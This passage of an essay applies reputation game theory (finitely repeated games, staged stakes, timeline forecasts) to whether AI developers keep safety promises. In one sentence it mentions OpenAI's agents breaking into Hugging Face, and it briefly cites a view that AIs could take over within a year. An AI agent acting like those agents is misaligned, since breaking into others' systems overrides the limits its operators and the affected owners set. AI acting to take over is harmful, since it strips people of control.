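Kreps and Wilson showed with the chain store that a reputation can still matter when interactions have a known end, if people are slightly unsure of an actor's aims. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, applied the same idea to two players who each gain by betraying the other. If each suspects that the other may be someone who returns cooperation, both can have reason to cooperate until close to the end.

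In an example from Salonen and Wiberg, a trade union club chooses a chair for each of five terms. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the members in every term. An abler one is worth 1 if he follows the policy they want and 0 if he follows the policy they dislike. The members think there is one chance in three that the abler candidate shares their aims, so for a single term they would choose the dull one.

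With five terms, the members choose the abler candidate for the first four. In the first three, he follows their policy whatever his aims, because keeping the job is worth more to him than one term of his own policy. If he secretly prefers the other policy, he switches to it half the time in the fourth term and would always switch in the fifth. After four terms of good behaviour, the members think he is as likely to share their aims as not, and they reappoint him half the time.

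Suppose the last term matters ten times as much to everyone as each of the others. An opportunist then has a much stronger reason to reach it with a clean record. In the corresponding equilibrium, the members reappoint him for that term only one time in twenty. If they reappointed him more often, every opportunist would behave perfectly in the fourth term. The members would then learn nothing from a clean record, and their estimate would stay at one in three, which is too low to appoint him.

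Doubt about motives therefore sustains cooperation in the early rounds, which is enough to answer Selten. It does much less in a final round that is far more important than the rest. The members in the example can at least protect themselves by choosing the dull candidate, and a customer can similarly refuse to connect a new model to sensitive systems. But members of the public who doubt a developer's promise about a dangerous model have no such option, and they face the risk whether or not they believe the promise.

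### Splitting one large decision into many

If the trouble comes from a single decision that outweighs the rest, dividing it into smaller ones may help. *Credibility*, a set of course notes on the book *Thinking Strategically* by Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, gives the example of contracts with home builders. An owner who pays the builder in stages never has much to lose at any one time.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied how people should set the stakes of a series of decisions. In each round of their model, an adviser learns which decision would be best and tells a decision-maker, who may secretly want something else. If the decision-maker ever acts on those other aims, the adviser stops giving useful information. When the possible conflict between them is large, it is best to start with unimportant decisions and move on to more important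 ones. A biased decision-maker then has a reason to follow the early advice, because the most valuable advice is still to come. Both sides also prefer to spread the total stakes over as many rounds as possible.

Suppose a developer could gain 100 by breaking its promises about powerful AI. If everything depends on one release, the developer could gain all 100 in a single decision, with no later trust to lose. If outsiders can divide the same stakes equally among ten releases and check each one before relying on the next, the developer gains only 10 by breaking the first promise and risks losing their trust for the other nine releases. It has no later trust to lose only at the last release, when it could gain just 10.

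Equal steps may be hard to arrange, because AI capabilities tend to build on one another. If each of ten steps is twice as large as the one before, the last step accounts for about half of the total. Atakan and colleagues also found that when the conflict of interest is greater, the stakes should start smaller and grow faster. An observer would see many years of good conduct in small matters, followed by a few very large decisions close together.

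Outsiders also control only some of the stakes. Customers can give an AI agent access to one system at a time, and a regulator can license a model for limited uses before allowing wider release, but neither controls how quickly a developer's research advances inside the company. Moving in small steps therefore gives good protection against a developer exploiting customers' trust, but much weaker protection against it gaining a decisive lead between two inspections.

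### What a winner would still need

A developer with the world's most capable AI might still depend on other people for a long time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than the speed of technical progress will. They consider institutions an important source of stability, though in need of serious reform.

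In medicine, for example, a company might use AI to design a hundred promising drugs in a month, but it couldn't sell them without regulators, hospitals and volunteers for clinical trials. Amodei says American or European approval typically takes seven to eight years. He wants governments to shorten the process, but even if they halved it, a company that designed its drugs in 2027 would need regulators' goodwill until about 2031. Breaking a safety commitment in 2027 could do the company serious harm during that period, so pursuing the largest profits from AI may itself give a company reason to stay trustworthy.

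This argument is the best reply to the idea of a one-time prize, and it also weakens the claim that a winner would not need anyone. It depends on governments still being able to refuse the winner something it wants. A company that controlled automated weapons, or that a government depended on for military strength, might not need approval for anything.

Governments can also depend on developers. World leaders continued to consult OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If a developer offered cures and economic growth that nobody else could provide, governments might forgive almost any broken promise. The developer would still benefit from being seen as legitimate, but it could retain that status without keeping its promises.

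### A developer's own stake in avoiding disaster

The people who run an AI company would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and releasing a model without the promised safeguards adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. Its owners would lose $10 billion on average, even if nobody learned of the breach. This incentive to keep the promise grows with the danger and does not depend on anyone surviving to punish the company.

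The incentive to hold back is weaker if the developer believes that a rival will take the same risk anyway. Holding back might then reduce the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $2 billion to the developer's owners. If they also expect to lose most of their business to that rival, they may decide that going ahead is safer for them.

A developer's concern for its own survival also protects people only to the extent that the developer estimates the danger accurately. Suppose five developers are each considering a release that would be too risky, and each has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will go ahead, exposing everyone to the danger even if the others hold back.

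Fear of disaster has already caused some delay. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although it had not promised to. OpenAI then joined the call for slower development but did not commit to concrete measures, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Self-preservation may well do more than reputation to make companies careful about the most dangerous models. But self-preservation gives a developer a reason to take the precautions it thinks necessary, which may differ from those it promised. If a developer has convinced itself that a model is safe, it has no selfish reason to wait for outsiders to agree.

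### How soon the end might come

Forecasts of AI progress affect these arguments because they bear on how long a developer will keep needing trust. On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different views. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

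Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

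A 35–65% chance that such AI arrives before 2028 amounts to a yearly chance of about 31–60%. If its arrival freed its developer from needing anyone's trust, a promise could withstand a one-time gain from breaking it of only 1.9 times the usual gain at the lower end of that range, assuming a discount factor of 0.95 and permanent distrust after a breach. At the upper end, the limit would be 0.6 times, so even an ordinary promise to meet the full standard would fail. If such AI freed its developer only half the time, the limits would be about 4 and 2 times the usual gain.

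Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume it will. They point to a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers AI agents produced. They don't estimate the yearly chance that a developer will stop needing outsiders, but their view suggests it is low. If it were 5%, a promise could withstand a one-time gain of 9.3 times the usual gain.

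The two groups' evidence conflicts less than it seems to. An AI system can greatly speed up a company's research by writing code and running experiments, even if it can't produce a good paper by itself. The groups' forecasts also concern different events, since Lifland and colleagues mainly predict what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues focus on how long it will take to affect society. A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 and end a developer's dependence on its research staff, while the company continued to need customers, regulators and courts for another decade. In that case, the staff, who are among the strongest enforcers of reputation, would lose their leverage early, while the other enforcers would keep theirs.

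Forecasts of advanced AI vary widely and change quickly, so no single date can be relied on heavily. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update brought the group's expectations forward again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes an even wider range of opinion. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain sceptical. When expectations can change this much in a few months, a promise that was credible in January can stop being credible by November, even though the developer's character and the wording of the promise have not changed.

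On longer forecasts, most of the case against reputation fails because there is no agreed last round, a winner would still need other people, and a one-time prize would have to be very large to outweigh many years of trust. On any forecast, an opportunist may be saving its reputation for one exceptional opportunity, since that danger doesn't depend on how soon the relationship ends. On shorter forecasts, the one-time prize and the winner's independence also become serious problems, provided the gain comes only once and governments can no longer refuse the winner what it needs.

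A developer's concern for its reputation depends more on its own expectations about AI than on the correct forecast. Amodei wrote in 2026 that if AI keeps improving at its established rate for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A chief executive who believes this has less reason to protect the company's name for the 2030s than one who expects decades of ordinary competition. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a company's discount factor from its leaders' predictions. The leaders who speak most urgently about the dangers of powerful AI often also expect it soonest, so the credibility of their promises about it has to depend more on their character, or on the law, than on what they would lose by breaking them.
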